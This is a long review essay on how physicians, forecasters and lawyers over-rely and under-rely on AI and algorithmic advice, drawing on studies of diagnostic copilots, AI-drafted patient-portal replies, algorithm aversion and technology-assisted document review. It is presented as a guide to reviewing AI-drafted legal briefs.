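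Physicians who agree with a wrong AI suggestion might have made the same mistake without it. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family physicians conducted 260 consultations with simulated patients. The AI ran in every consultation, but physicians saw its suggestions in only some of them. When its main suggestion was wrong, physicians gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time if they could see it and 38.8% if they couldn't. The difference was not statistically significant, and most of the agreement would probably have happened anyway, because difficult cases mislead both physicians and models. Seeing the suggestions did help overall. Physicians included a correct diagnosis in their top three in 74.6% of consultations where they saw the suggestions and 62.3% where they didn't.

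### Both errors in the same physicians

Recording each physician's own answer before showing the advice, as Schemmer and colleagues propose, avoids this problem. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that, measured this way, physicians who started out wrong adopted the model's correct advice 64.3% of the time, and those who started out right resisted its wrong advice 64.6% of the time. The same group of physicians therefore under-relied about a third of the time when they were wrong and the advice was right, and over-relied about as often when the reverse was true.

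*Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) found lower rates of correction. Physicians who were initially wrong reached the right diagnosis in 35% to 47% of cases after seeing the AI's suggestions. The AI may also have been wrong in some of the remaining cases, so they may not all be under-reliance.

Over-reliance and under-reliance can do different amounts of damage even when they occur at the same rate. Suppose a physician is right on 70 of 100 cases, a model is right on 90, and their mistakes are unrelated. The model could correct her on 27 cases and mislead her on 7. At the rates above, she turns down about 10 useful corrections and gives up two or three right answers, so under-reliance leads to about four times as many wrong diagnoses as over-reliance. With a model that is right on only 60 cases, she turns down about 6 corrections and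 gives up about 10 right answers. Her habits are the same in both examples, so a profession can look too trusting in one trial and too stubborn in the next because the researchers chose a different tool or planted more errors.

The calculation assumes that she forms a view first, which a physician approving an AI-drafted reply to a patient may never do.

When the model's advice came with a supporting citation, physicians who had started out wrong adopted correct advice 77% of the time, compared with 34% without one. But physicians who had started out right resisted wrong advice only 35% of the time when it came with a citation, compared with 92% when it didn't. Answers with and without citations may have differed in other ways, so the citations may not explain the whole difference. Still, physicians seem to have treated a citation as a reason to accept an answer whether or not the answer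 was right, and AI-drafted briefs cite a source for almost every proposition of law.

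## Forecasters who rejected a more accurate model

Evidence that people resist good advice from formulas is decades older than the cockpit experiments. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl compared clinical prediction, in which an expert studies the case and forms a judgment, with statistical prediction, in which a formula combines the facts. He reviewed 20 studies on matters such as academic performance and parole violations, and the formulas did better than the people. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) also cites a later meta-analysis of 136 studies, in which formulas outperformed human forecasters by 10% on average.

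Clinical psychologists, whom Meehl's findings concerned, responded to them with "hostility and disbelief", according to Daniel Kahneman (quoted in Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019, *Algorithm appreciation*). As similar anecdotes accumulated, researchers on judgment came to assume that people distrust algorithms, but decades passed before anyone tested this assumption.

### Betting on the model or on a person

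Dietvorst and colleagues ran five experiments. In the first, 361 people in a university laboratory played the part of an admissions officer. They saw eight facts, such as test scores and essay quality, about each of a series of real MBA students and predicted each student's class rank on a measure of success that combined grades, classmates' respect and career. A statistical model also predicted each student's rank from the same facts.

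The experimenters divided the participants into four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and saw the right answer after each, another saw the model's 15 forecasts with the right answers, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for all of the next ten students, at $1 for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth.

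Betting on the model would have earned participants $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for betting on their own forecasts. Yet people who had seen the model perform chose it much less often than people who hadn't, and mostly bet on the human forecasts. Assuming that between 30% and 70% of participants chose the model overall, the published test statistics imply that seeing both forecasters perform reduced the model's share by roughly 40 percentage points. In a larger online experiment, where 1,036 people ranked US states by airline passengers, the drop was roughly 15 points. The model in that experiment made about half as much error as the participants, which may be why the drop was smaller.

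Across the five experiments, 83% of the people who saw both forecasters perform saw the model forecast more accurately. These people were still less likely to choose the model than people who had not seen it perform, though in one of four comparisons the difference could have been due to chance.

Dietvorst and colleagues argue that people rejected the model because they forgive a human's errors more readily than a machine's. A driver will shrug off a slow detour taken on a hunch but may stop trusting a GPS that makes the same mistake. In all four experiments that varied what people saw, seeing the model's errors lowered confidence in the model, while seeing the human's larger errors lowered confidence in the human in only one. People also turned away from the model when the alternative was a stranger's forecasts, so vanity about their own forecasts can't be the whole explanation.

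Some loss of confidence in the model was reasonable. In the airline task, people with no experience of the model expected it to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it ranked only 6 correctly. They also expected a person to get 17 right, but people got only 2. Many participants who saw that the model was less accurate than they had expected switched to a human forecaster, who was even less accurate.

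People don't always turn against a program after seeing it err. Logg and colleagues cite experiments by Dijkstra in which people working on logic problems agreed more with an argument when they thought it came from an "expert system", an advice-giving program, than when they thought it came from a person. They kept this preference even after the program made mistakes. A legal brief is more like a written argument than like a percentile forecast, so the forecasting result may not apply to text.

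### Output that people can edit

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, tested whether people would accept an imperfect model if they could change its output. They asked 288 people to predict high-school students' percentiles on a maths test, and told them that the model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When participants could not change the model's forecasts, 32% chose to use them, compared with 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles.

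The size of the permitted change hardly mattered. In another experiment, 47% of people accepted the model when they could not change its forecasts, 71% when they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and 68% when they could move it by up to 2. Those allowed 10 percentiles moved the forecasts by only 5 on average.

Another group in the first of these experiments did not have to choose whether to adopt the model. They saw its forecast for each student and then entered any number they liked. Their answers differed from the model's by about 8 percentiles on average, compared with 19 for people who forecast without seeing it. They stayed fairly close to the model's forecasts, even though two-thirds of people had rejected the same model when they had to accept all of its forecasts or none.

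Similarly, a lawyer reviewing an AI draft starts with text already on the screen and can change any word of it. If the result carries over, the freedom to edit should make lawyers more willing to use drafts, and the draft will still shape most of what they file. However, nobody in these experiments edited prose, and a forecast is a single number.

Editing a model's forecasts may also make people less responsive to its errors. In the last experiment, some participants had to use the model's forecasts unchanged for a first round, while others could adjust them. Everyone then learned how far off the forecasts had been. Participants who could not adjust the forecasts became less satisfied with the process and less confident in it, while those who could did not. For the next round, 30% of those who had been able to adjust the forecasts chose to use the model without changes, compared with 12%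 of those who had not.

That outcome is good when the model is the better forecaster and nobody can tell which of its forecasts are wrong, but it is worrying for a brief. A lawyer who has reworded thirty sentences may feel that she has reviewed the draft, and may trust the next one more, without having opened any of the cases it cites. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a study of supply-chain companies in which experts' large adjustments to computer forecasts reduced error, while their small ones were unnecessary. Large adjustments can help when a person knows something the model doesn't, which for a lawyer would usually be something she learned by reading the source.

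### The same advice under two labels

Logg and colleagues argue that most tests of algorithm aversion don't separate distrust of algorithms from overconfidence, since either could lead someone to choose her own forecast over a model's. People also discount advice from other people, typically moving only 30–35% of the way towards it. To isolate the effect of the source, Logg and colleagues gave everyone the same advice and changed only the label.

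The researchers measured *weight on advice*, which is the change in a person's answer divided by the distance between the first answer and the advice. If someone guesses that a man in a photograph weighs 143 pounds, receives advice of 163, and changes the guess to 153, the weight on advice is 10/20, or 50%.

| Task | Weight on advice from "an algorithm" | Weight on advice from "other people" |
|---|---|---|
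| A man's weight from a photograph | 45% | 30% |
| A song's position in the charts | 37% | 21% |
| How attractive one person would find another | 38% | 26% |

When Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment, the researchers expected people to prefer human advice.

This is consistent with the 2015 experiments. Logg and colleagues point out that Dietvorst's participants also tended to favour the model before they saw it perform, and that later papers wrongly cite the work as evidence of a general aversion to models. They repeated the airline task without showing anyone's past performance, and 88% of participants chose the model over another person's estimate, while 66% chose it over their own. In the 2018 experiments, only 47% of people doing the airline task chose the model over their own forecasts when they were told its average error and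 couldn't adjust its forecasts. The gap fits the idea that knowing about errors puts people off, though the experiments also differed in other ways, such as the number of forecasts at stake.

People who show algorithm appreciation can still rely on an algorithm too little. In another experiment, Logg and colleagues told some participants that the algorithm's estimate drew on 314 people's guesses. An average of 314 guesses is almost certain to be more accurate than a single guess, so participants should have moved nearly all the way to it. They moved only 34% of the way, compared with 24% towards one random person's guess.

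Logg and colleagues compared 70 people who worked in US national security with 301 members of the public. Both groups did the weight task and made three forecasts, including whether Britain would formally begin leaving the EU by July 2017. The public again gave more weight to advice when it came from an algorithm. The professionals gave little weight to advice from either source, and were less accurate than the public when the advice came from an algorithm.

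Overconfidence describes this better than algorithm aversion, since the professionals discounted human forecasters heavily too. The accuracy result rests on only three events, and the two groups differed in many ways besides expertise. Still, Logg and colleagues cite a similar finding that experienced attorneys gave less weight to advice than law students did when estimating verdicts. This kind of under-reliance requires a professional to have an opinion already. A lawyer who knows the field may have one about a brief's main argument, but is unlikely to have one about the page number of a quotation.

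### Which tasks people hand over

Castelo, Lehmann and Bos (2019), in *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*, found that people trust and use algorithms less for tasks that seem subjective. *Let the Machine Decide*, their summary of the research, describes an experiment with real advertisements. For dating advice, 2.1% of viewers clicked on an ad offering a human adviser and 0.5% on one offering an algorithm. For financial advice, the rates were 1.8% and 1.6%, too close to show a clear preference.

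People relied on an algorithm more when the task seemed objective, and the researchers could change how objective it seemed. They asked people to predict a stock index with an algorithm's help. In one group, people relied on it about twice as much after reading that share prices depend on numerical indicators as after reading that feelings and intuition drive them. The description of share prices made little difference in another group, which had also read that algorithms can create art and music and understand emotions.

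The effect may therefore be weaker for language models, whose human-like abilities are well known. Where it persists, it would lead a lawyer to trust the wrong parts of a draft. Citations, dates and quotations look like objective matters suited to a machine, while tone and persuasion look like human ones, so she may rewrite good prose and leave invented citations in place.

Two recent meta-analyses have tried to reconcile the findings. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, combined 440 results from 76,142 participants and found a small average aversion, with responses to AI 0.21 standard deviations less favourable than responses to people. They argue that the aversion is often an artifact of how researchers study it. Their published analysis output, *Descriptive Statistics*, gives the breakdown:

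| Feature of the experiment | Average preference for AI, in standard deviations (negative means aversion) |
|---|---|
| The human alternative was an expert | −0.27 |
| The human alternative was not an expert | 0.01 |
| AI had extensive autonomy | −0.28 |
| AI had limited autonomy | −0.05 |
| Published 2015–2019 | −0.42 |
| Published 2020 or later | −0.12 |

On these figures, people should have little objection to a drafting tool whose output a professional must approve, because such a tool has limited autonomy. The results for subjective and objective tasks (−0.26 and −0.19) differed in the direction Castelo and colleagues would predict, but the difference was well within what chance could produce. Results varied so much that a new experiment could easily find strong aversion or strong appreciation. Only 67 of the 440 results measured actual behaviour, so they are limited evidence about reliance.

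Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation*, proposed that people prefer AI only when they consider it more capable than a person and think the task needs no personal treatment. Across 442 results, people preferred AI by 0.27 standard deviations when both conditions held, and preferred humans by 0.50 otherwise. Forecasting a product's sales meets both conditions, according to MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others*, while diagnosing skin cancer fails the second because people want individual attention. The second condition is the more informative one, since people generally prefer whatever they think works better. It suggests that the same lawyer might welcome an AI-drafted chronology and dislike an AI-drafted letter to a grieving client.

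The aversion may disappear when people only have to judge an answer. In Antoniou's *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (2025), participants evaluated answers to economic questions, with varying information about whether a human or an algorithm had produced them, and showed no systematic preference for the human answers.

### Why both literatures can be right

The forecasting and cockpit experiments put people in very different positions, and a lawyer reviewing an AI draft is more like the students in the cockpit.

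| | Forecasting (Dietvorst and colleagues, 2015) | Simulated cockpit (Skitka and colleagues) | Reviewing an AI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice offered | Use the model for every paid forecast or for none | Follow or ignore each prompt from an aid already running | Keep or change each statement |
| Whether errors are visible | The right answer appeared next to the forecast | Only to a student who looked at the gauge or map | Only to a reader who looks up the source |
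| Whether feedback arrives | After every practice forecast | The gauge returned to normal after ten seconds | Weeks later from an opponent or judge, or never |
| What checking costs | Nothing | A glance away from a demanding task | Several minutes per citation |

Accepting the model also saved participants no work in the 2015 experiments, because they made their own forecasts whichever option they chose. A reviewer who accepts a statement in a draft avoids the work of checking it, such as a trip to the law library. The experiments therefore removed one of the main temptations to over-rely.

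Dietvorst and colleagues expected people to be much more willing to use algorithms whose errors they do not see. Nearly every numerical forecast is off by some amount, so anyone who sees the right answers will repeatedly see the model err. An AI draft has fewer errors, and most of them are hidden. If they are right, a lawyer's trust in AI drafts should grow with each brief that draws no complaint, including any that contained errors nobody caught.

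But feedback does not always drive people away from a tool. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human-AI synergy*, re-analysed 74 studies of people working with AI and found that only 10 had told participants the right answers as they went along. Measured against the person or the AI working alone, whichever was better, people working with AI tended to do better in those 10 studies than in the other 64. The evidence is tentative, and none of the studies compared groups with and without feedback. The results may differ from Dietvorst's because feedback is more useful to people who can decide item by item. Someone who learns that a tool is good at summaries and bad at quotations can keep the summaries and check the quotations, whereas Dietvorst's participants could only keep the model or drop it.

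Over-reliance and under-reliance could also occur within a single review, because some faults are much easier to spot than others. A lawyer will notice a misspelled client name or a clumsy opening without looking anything up, and might reject a draft whose law is sound because of it. If the opening reads well, she has less reason to look up the cases that follow.

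## Physicians reviewing AI-drafted replies to patients

A physician answering patients' messages may have to decide twenty times a day whether to use an AI draft. Patients write through a portal, which is a website or app connected to their medical record. Olsen (2026) reports in *Patient messages to providers have skyrocketed, study finds* that patients sent 153% more messages in 2025 than in 2020. Health systems adopted drafting tools to cope with the volume.

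*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a tool worked in a Dutch university hospital. Software sorted each message into one of four categories, such as medications or test results. A language model then drafted a reply using the message, instructions for that category and selected facts from the patient's chart, such as age and allergies. The clinician saw the message and the draft together and could edit the draft or start from a blank page, but had to review the draft before sending anything.

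A clinician therefore makes the adoption decision and the review decision within a minute or two of each other, while a lawyer might make them years apart. The record system logs which starting point she chose and what she sent, but not whether she checked it.

### Four faulty drafts among eighteen

*Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (Biro and colleagues, 2025) reports a simulation in which 20 practising primary care physicians from 13 clinics reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 invented patient messages. Four of the drafts contained serious faults. On average, physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, and only one corrected all four.

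Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four faults. At least 13 physicians missed each one. Fifteen missed the child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, so the average implies that about 13 missed each of the other three.

| What was wrong with the draft | Kind of fault | Physicians who missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelled the name of a medicine | False statement | About 13 of 20 |
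| Gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination | False statement | About 13 of 20 |
| Did not recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot | Missing content | About 13 of 20 |
| Treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis as a stomach bug | Missing content | 15 of 20 |

Physicians missed both kinds of fault about equally often. Missing content is usually harder to find, but here the patient's message described the symptoms, so a physician who formed her own view from it before reading the draft had a good chance of noticing what the draft lacked. The ketoacidosis draft gave general information about stomach viruses instead of an urgent warning. A stomach virus was a plausible explanation, and a physician who accepted it had little reason to look for another.

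Between 35% and 45% of the physicians, or seven to nine people, sent each faulty draft without edits. Since 13 to 15 missed each fault, roughly four to eight physicians edited each draft but left the fault in. Edits are therefore weak evidence that a physician has checked a draft.

Afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% said the drafts were safe to use. Biro and colleagues suggest that the many sound drafts may have made physicians less vigilant. This explanation fits the cockpit research on complacency, but the simulation could not test it because every physician saw the same mix of sound and faulty drafts.

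The study also had no group of physicians writing replies without AI. Some would probably have overlooked the ketoacidosis anyway, and those who approved the old vaccine advice may not have known the new guidance. The misspelled medicine is easier to attribute to the draft, since a physician writing from scratch would be unlikely to make the same typo. With only 20 people and 13 misses, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 82%. A catch rate also doesn't measure how much sound text the same physicians needlessly rewrote.

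### How often clinicians start from a draft

In practice, clinicians don't use most drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (Mandal et al., 2025) analysed the record system's logs for 75 health professionals at a large New York health system over about ten months and found that they used 19.4% of the drafts.

NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* reports that professionals chose to start with the AI draft in 19.4% of cases "where a draft was shown." The tool wrote a draft for every message, but 80% of messages received no reply. If drafts were mostly shown when someone was writing a reply, professionals used them for about 4% of all messages. If 19.4% were instead a share of all messages, they would have used drafts for 97% of their replies.

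Use of the drafts rose from 12% to 20% as the health system improved the prompts (the instructions given to the model), and physicians accounted for much of the increase. Better drafts are the obvious explanation, though staff were also becoming more familiar with the tool. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes another live trial, in which better prompts reduced the number of "thumbs down" ratings but did not change use. Use in that trial was 17.5% overall and reached 35.8% in a later period, after nurses had joined.

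The New York professionals preferred drafts that were short, readable and informative. Physicians favoured concise, neutral text, while support staff were more receptive to a warm tone. A reader can judge length and tone in a few seconds without opening the patient's chart, so a well-written draft with a clinical error could easily get through this first check.

### How much editing a draft would need

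If most drafts need heavy editing, discarding them makes sense. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) estimated the editing load in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, using 146,000 conversations from a health system served by Dartmouth researchers. About 144,000 of these were training data, and the test sets contained 700 messages in total. The researchers compared each draft with a reply that a clinician had written independently, rather than having clinicians edit the drafts.

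A specially trained model looked for each sentence of the clinician's reply in the draft. From the matches, the researchers calculated *precision*, the share of the draft that the clinician's reply also contained, and *recall*, the share of the clinician's reply that the draft covered. They combined the two in a score called edit-F1:

edit-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a draft has ten sentences and the clinician's reply has four, two of which match sentences in the draft. Precision is 0.2, recall is 0.5, and edit-F1 is about 0.29. Seegmiller and colleagues would interpret this score as a 29% reduction in editing compared with writing from scratch.

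The best models scored only 0.25 to 0.26, but one clinician's reply scored 0.24 when the researchers used it as a draft for another clinician. Much of the apparent editing load therefore reflects differences in how clinicians would answer the same patient. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the commercial models tested, covered 43% of what the clinician wrote, compared with 25% for a colleague's reply, but 80% of its own text had no match in the clinician's reply.

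Clinicians might not delete all that unmatched text. Leaving in a harmless extra sentence takes no time, so the score may overstate how much they would edit. But if they also leave in sentences that are wrong, a low editing load would be a sign of over-reliance.

Without special training or prompting, the models mostly wrote too much. Small models offered a medical assessment in 89% of their drafts, compared with 34% of clinicians' replies, and proposed tests or treatment in 82%, compared with 19%. But these models also left out things that clinicians included, asking about symptoms in only 2% of their drafts, compared with 36% of clinicians' replies. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* gives the example of a 32-year-old woman who took medicine for acid reflux and complained of constant nausea. The AI draft told her that the medicine might require some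 adjustment in diet, while the physician asked whether she might be pregnant.

Further training on examples that covered such themes raised the share of drafts with symptom questions to 29%. These were small models that a hospital can run on its own computers, so the 2% figure may not apply to larger or newer models.

Tim Burdick, a family physician and co-author, guesses that a draft offers a substantial benefit only if physicians edit less than 30% of it. By that estimate, even the best drafts tested would rarely be worth using. But Burdick says physicians he works with report saving about 25% of their time on shorter messages. The researchers have not yet measured editing time.

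### Time saved and time spent reading

Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues measured how long 100 clinicians spent on 919 replies. The table gives medians, so the times for each stage do not add up to the totals.

| Starting point | Seconds before starting the reply | Seconds writing | Seconds in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank page | 34 | 88 | 157 |
| Draft, with almost all of it replaced | 54 | 100 | 171 |
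| Draft, with a meaningful part kept | 53 | 74 | 153 |

Clinicians who kept a meaningful part of the draft spent 14 fewer seconds writing but 19 more seconds before they began. The four-second difference in total time could easily be due to chance. A typical draft in this group had 53 words, which take about 13 seconds to read at an ordinary pace of 240 words a minute. The extra 19 seconds therefore leave time for one reading and little else, though clinicians may have checked facts while they edited.

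In New York, replies that started from a draft took a median of 331 seconds, compared with 355 for those written from scratch. But reading a draft takes time even if the clinician doesn't use it. TechTarget quotes the researchers' estimate that reviewing a draft adds 135% to the time needed to read the patient's message. If a message takes 20 seconds to read, its draft takes another 27. A clinician who reads five such drafts and uses one would then spend 108 seconds on the four she rejects and save 24 on the one she uses.

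*AI Portal Replies Do Not Always Save Time* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a much larger study at Columbia University Irving Medical Center, which analysed 983,154 replies by 1,542 clinicians and found a similar split. After the hospital introduced drafts, patients waited 8.6% longer for a reply overall, but replies came 29.5% faster when clinicians used the tool. Clinicians probably used it more often for easy messages, which they would have answered quickly anyway, so the drafts probably don't account for the full 29.5%. After-hours work did not change significantly overall.

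Drafts may make the work less tiring even when they don't save time. *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* describes a pilot at Stanford in which clinicians used 20% of drafts and saved no measurable time, but their scores for task load and emotional exhaustion improved. This benefit could encourage clinicians to keep using drafts. However, part of the relief may come from thinking less about the patient's problem, which could lead a physician to miss a serious condition such as ketoacidosis.

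### Few drafts used, and perhaps too little checking

The Dutch clinicians kept a meaningful part of the AI draft in only 227 of their 919 replies, about a quarter. They started 58% of the replies from a draft, which looks like much wider use than in New York, but they replaced almost all of the text in more than half of those. In the 227 replies, the median overlap with the draft was 86%.

So clinicians discarded most drafts and kept the rest largely intact. They may have chosen good drafts that needed few changes, or chosen drafts that read well and then checked them lightly. The second possibility is a serious concern because physicians in Biro and colleagues' simulation let two-thirds of the faulty drafts through. If clinicians behave similarly in live practice, a hospital could have both low adoption and weak review.

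No study has measured both in the same clinicians, and the simulation's miss rate may not apply to clinicians who are free to ignore a draft. They will presumably discard many drafts with obvious faults, so the drafts they keep should contain fewer faults, but the ones that remain should be harder to spot than average.

Studies of live use also provide evidence of careful review. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, reports that clinicians needed to edit nearly all drafts before sending them. In one trial that Hu and colleagues describe, clinicians used only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. In another, physicians kept the pleasantries and changed the substance. These edits are difficult to reconcile with rubber-stamping. In the simulation, however, several physicians edited each faulty draft without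 removing the fault.

When clinicians use few drafts, weak review does less total harm, but each draft is no safer. Suppose clinicians write 1,000 replies and start 200 from drafts, 5% of which contain a serious fault. If they miss two-thirds of the faults, about 7 faulty replies reach patients. Now suppose better software cuts the fault rate to 2%, and clinicians therefore use drafts for 700 replies. At the same miss rate, about 9 faulty replies reach patients. Whether patients are worse off depends on how many of the additional 500 replies would have been faulty if clinicians had written them without drafts, which is why the missing control group matters.

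### Aversion or a sensible choice

Clinicians ignored four in five drafts, but many of the drafts were unnecessary or poor, and rejecting those is not algorithm aversion. Even a good draft has no value if the message needs no reply, and a clinician loses little by ignoring a draft that takes as long to use as typing a reply.

Blind ratings support the view that draft quality is a large part of the explanation. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026), six Mayo Clinic clinicians rated draft replies to 51 messages without knowing which system had written each draft. They judged that about 28% of drafts from Epic, the company that supplies the record system, needed no editing, compared with about 70% for two systems that first searched the hospital's records for relevant information. Dislike of AI cannot explain the gap,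 because AI wrote all the drafts. The messages required clinical judgment, though, so Epic's drafts might do better on routine requests.

Other ratings seem to point towards aversion. In *Large Language Model–Based Responses to Patients' In-Basket Messages* (Small, Wiesenfeld and colleagues, 2024), 16 primary care physicians at New York University rated AI drafts as comparable in quality to health professionals' replies. Yet professionals in the same health system used few of the drafts they were offered. The Dartmouth comparison helps explain this. A medically sound draft may still not say what a particular physician wants to tell a patient, and even a competent colleague's reply would save a clinician only about a quarter of the editing.

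Use of the drafts also varied widely between departments of the Dutch hospital, although all had the same tool and prompts. Orthopaedic clinicians started every reply from the draft, while oncologists did so for 21% of replies. The drafts may have suited orthopaedic questions better, or attitudes may have differed between departments. A general distrust of AI would not by itself explain the difference.

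To find out whether clinicians are averse to AI drafts or are sensibly rejecting poor ones, researchers could show them identical drafts, some labelled as written by an AI and others as written by a nurse. If clinicians started less often from the drafts labelled as AI, the label would be putting them off. Researchers could also have independent physicians rate used and discarded drafts without knowing which were which, leaving out messages that needed no reply. Clinicians were under-relying on the drafts if the discarded ones were just as accurate and would have needed just as little editing, but choosing well if the discarded ones were clearly worse.

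The logs would also need to record whether clinicians opened each draft and how long they spent on it, because a clinician who rejects drafts without reading them cannot be judging each one individually. That clinician might be averse to AI, or might have learned from many poor drafts that the next one is unlikely to help.

Measuring how well physicians review drafts requires a different experiment. Researchers could add deliberate errors to AI drafts in a realistic test inbox, let physicians discard any draft, and have a second group answer the same messages without AI. Comparing the errors that remain in the drafts physicians keep with those the second group makes would show how much harm the drafts add.

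## Lawyers' distrust of discovery software and of text labelled as AI-written

Lawyers were arguing about whether to trust software long before it could draft a brief. In American civil litigation, each side can require the other to hand over relevant documents in a stage called discovery (disclosure in England). A large company may hold hundreds of thousands of emails and memos, and someone has to find the relevant ones. Lawyers have done this by reading everything and searching for keywords. More recently they have used technology-assisted review, in which software learns from people's decisions about some of the documents and ranks the rest.

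Hospitals still don't know how many faults clinicians miss in AI-drafted replies. In legal discovery, researchers found a way to measure what each review method missed, and the results helped persuade courts.

### Searches that found a fifth of the documents

Recall measures the share of relevant documents that a search finds, and precision measures the share of the documents it finds that are relevant. If a collection contains 1,000 relevant documents and a search returns 500, of which 400 are relevant, recall is 40% and precision is 80%. A lawyer can judge precision by reading the results, but not recall, because the results don't include the documents the search missed.

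*An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985) studied document searches in a real lawsuit. The defence had loaded almost 40,000 documents, about 350,000 pages, into an IBM system that could search every word. Its two principal lawyers made 51 requests for information, and paralegals who knew the case turned them into searches. The lawyers said they needed at least 75% of the relevant documents, and each search continued until the lawyer stated in writing that the results met this standard.

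Blair and Maron then took random samples from parts of the collection where they expected to find missed documents. They gave the samples to the lawyers without telling them that the searches had not found these documents. Across the 40 requests they analysed, precision averaged 79% and recall averaged 20%. The recall figure is an upper limit, since the parts they did not sample may have contained more missed documents.

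The searches failed because nobody could predict the words other people had used. Some writers called the accident at the centre of the case an "event" or a "difficulty", and people who might be to blame tended to choose the vaguer words. For one request the paralegals had used three key terms, and Blair and Maron later found 26 more that led to relevant documents. When a lawyer repeated five of the searches, average recall was 15%, compared with 11% for the paralegals, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

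The lawyers were good at recognising relevant documents, and judged the same documents almost identically when they saw them again. They made an omission error by assuming that the search had found most of the relevant documents. Blair and Maron attribute this to users seeing only the retrieved documents, most of which are useful. Similarly, a lawyer who finds that all thirty citations in an AI draft are sound still knows little about whether the draft has left out another case she needs.

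### Software against human reviewers

Lawyers trusted keyword searches too much, but many were sceptical of software that made more of the decisions. In *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient*, Grossman and Cormack (2011) wrote that people typically regarded such software as cheaper than reading every document, but inferior. They tested this belief with data from a 2009 exercise run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, in which teams searched 836,165 emails and attachments from the energy company Enron for documents that answered mock legal requests.

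A team from the University of Waterloo handled four of the five requests in the comparison, and the company H5 handled the fifth. The Waterloo team first searched the collection and marked about 12,500 documents as relevant or not. It used these decisions to train a program, originally developed to filter spam, to estimate how likely each remaining document was to be relevant. People then read the documents with the highest scores, and the team used their decisions to work out where to stop. A person looked at every document the team handed over, but on average the team read less than 2% of the collection per request.

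For manual review, Grossman and Cormack used the decisions of law students and professional document reviewers, who had read samples from the same collection. Their *Selected Court Citations*, which compiles rulings that cite their work, includes an Irish judgment that gives both sets of averages.

| Method | Average recall | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Technology-assisted review | 76.7% | 84.7% |
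| Manual review | 59.3% | 31.7% |

The comparison has weaknesses. Cormack belonged to the Waterloo team, so he was partly assessing his own work. The standard of correctness may also have favoured the teams. A senior lawyer had the final say on each request, but ruled only on the decisions that teams appealed. A team had more reason to appeal a reviewer's mistake that hurt its score than one that helped it. The success of two teams also does not establish that all such software is better than people. Recall ranged from 67% to 86% with the software and from 25% to 80% without it, so the best manual review found a larger share of the relevant documents than the worst software-assisted one.

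Manual review was still a poor benchmark. Grossman and Cormack cite an earlier study by the computer scientist Ellen Voorhees, in which pairs of people judged the same documents. Of the documents that at least one person in a pair considered relevant, both considered only 42% to 49% relevant.

### Permission without compulsion

Judges began to accept the software soon afterwards. In *Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012), Andrew Peck, a federal magistrate judge in New York, approved its use and wrote that the goal was higher recall and precision at a cost proportionate to the value of the case. The same year, another New York judge, Shira Scheindlin, wrote that the FBI would have been wise to test its manual review with search software. A third, Denise Cote, noted in 2014 that software had a better record than people but that both "fell well short" of finding everything. Courts in Ireland, England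 and Australia later drew on the same research.

American courts generally did not require lawyers to use the software. In *Hyles v. New York City* (2016), Peck considered it the better method but refused to order the city to use it, because the party producing documents may choose how to search for them. Lawyers who distrusted the software could therefore still avoid it.

### Why the sampling test doesn't work on a brief

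Lawyers can defend a technology-assisted review by sampling the documents it rejected. Suppose a company has 100,000 documents and the review selects 10,000, of which 8,000 are relevant. The lawyers read a random sample of 1,500 from the 90,000 rejected documents and find 30 relevant, or 2%. That implies about 1,800 relevant documents among those rejected, so recall is 8,000 out of 9,800, or about 82%. Allowing for chance in the sample, the true figure is probably between 76% and 86%.

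Lawyers can use this result without trusting or even understanding the software, as long as they trust whoever read the sample. The same test works on a manual review, so a sceptic can compare the two methods instead of assuming that people are better.

Williams points out that the test requires a fixed set of documents of known size. The precedents and arguments that a brief leaves out do not form such a set, so a lawyer cannot sample them to estimate how much is missing.

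Sampling is also a weak check on what the brief does contain. If one of thirty citations is fabricated and the lawyer checks ten at random, she will miss it two times out of three. A court may accept a document review that finds 82% of the relevant documents, but it will not accept a brief in which one of the 30 cases does not exist.

Statistical methods have some use for generated documents, although Williams concludes that they do not apply. A firm could check every statement in 200 drafts from the same tool and learn how often it misquotes judges. That rate would help the firm decide how thoroughly to check the next draft, but the lawyer could not use it to identify which quotation in that draft is wrong.

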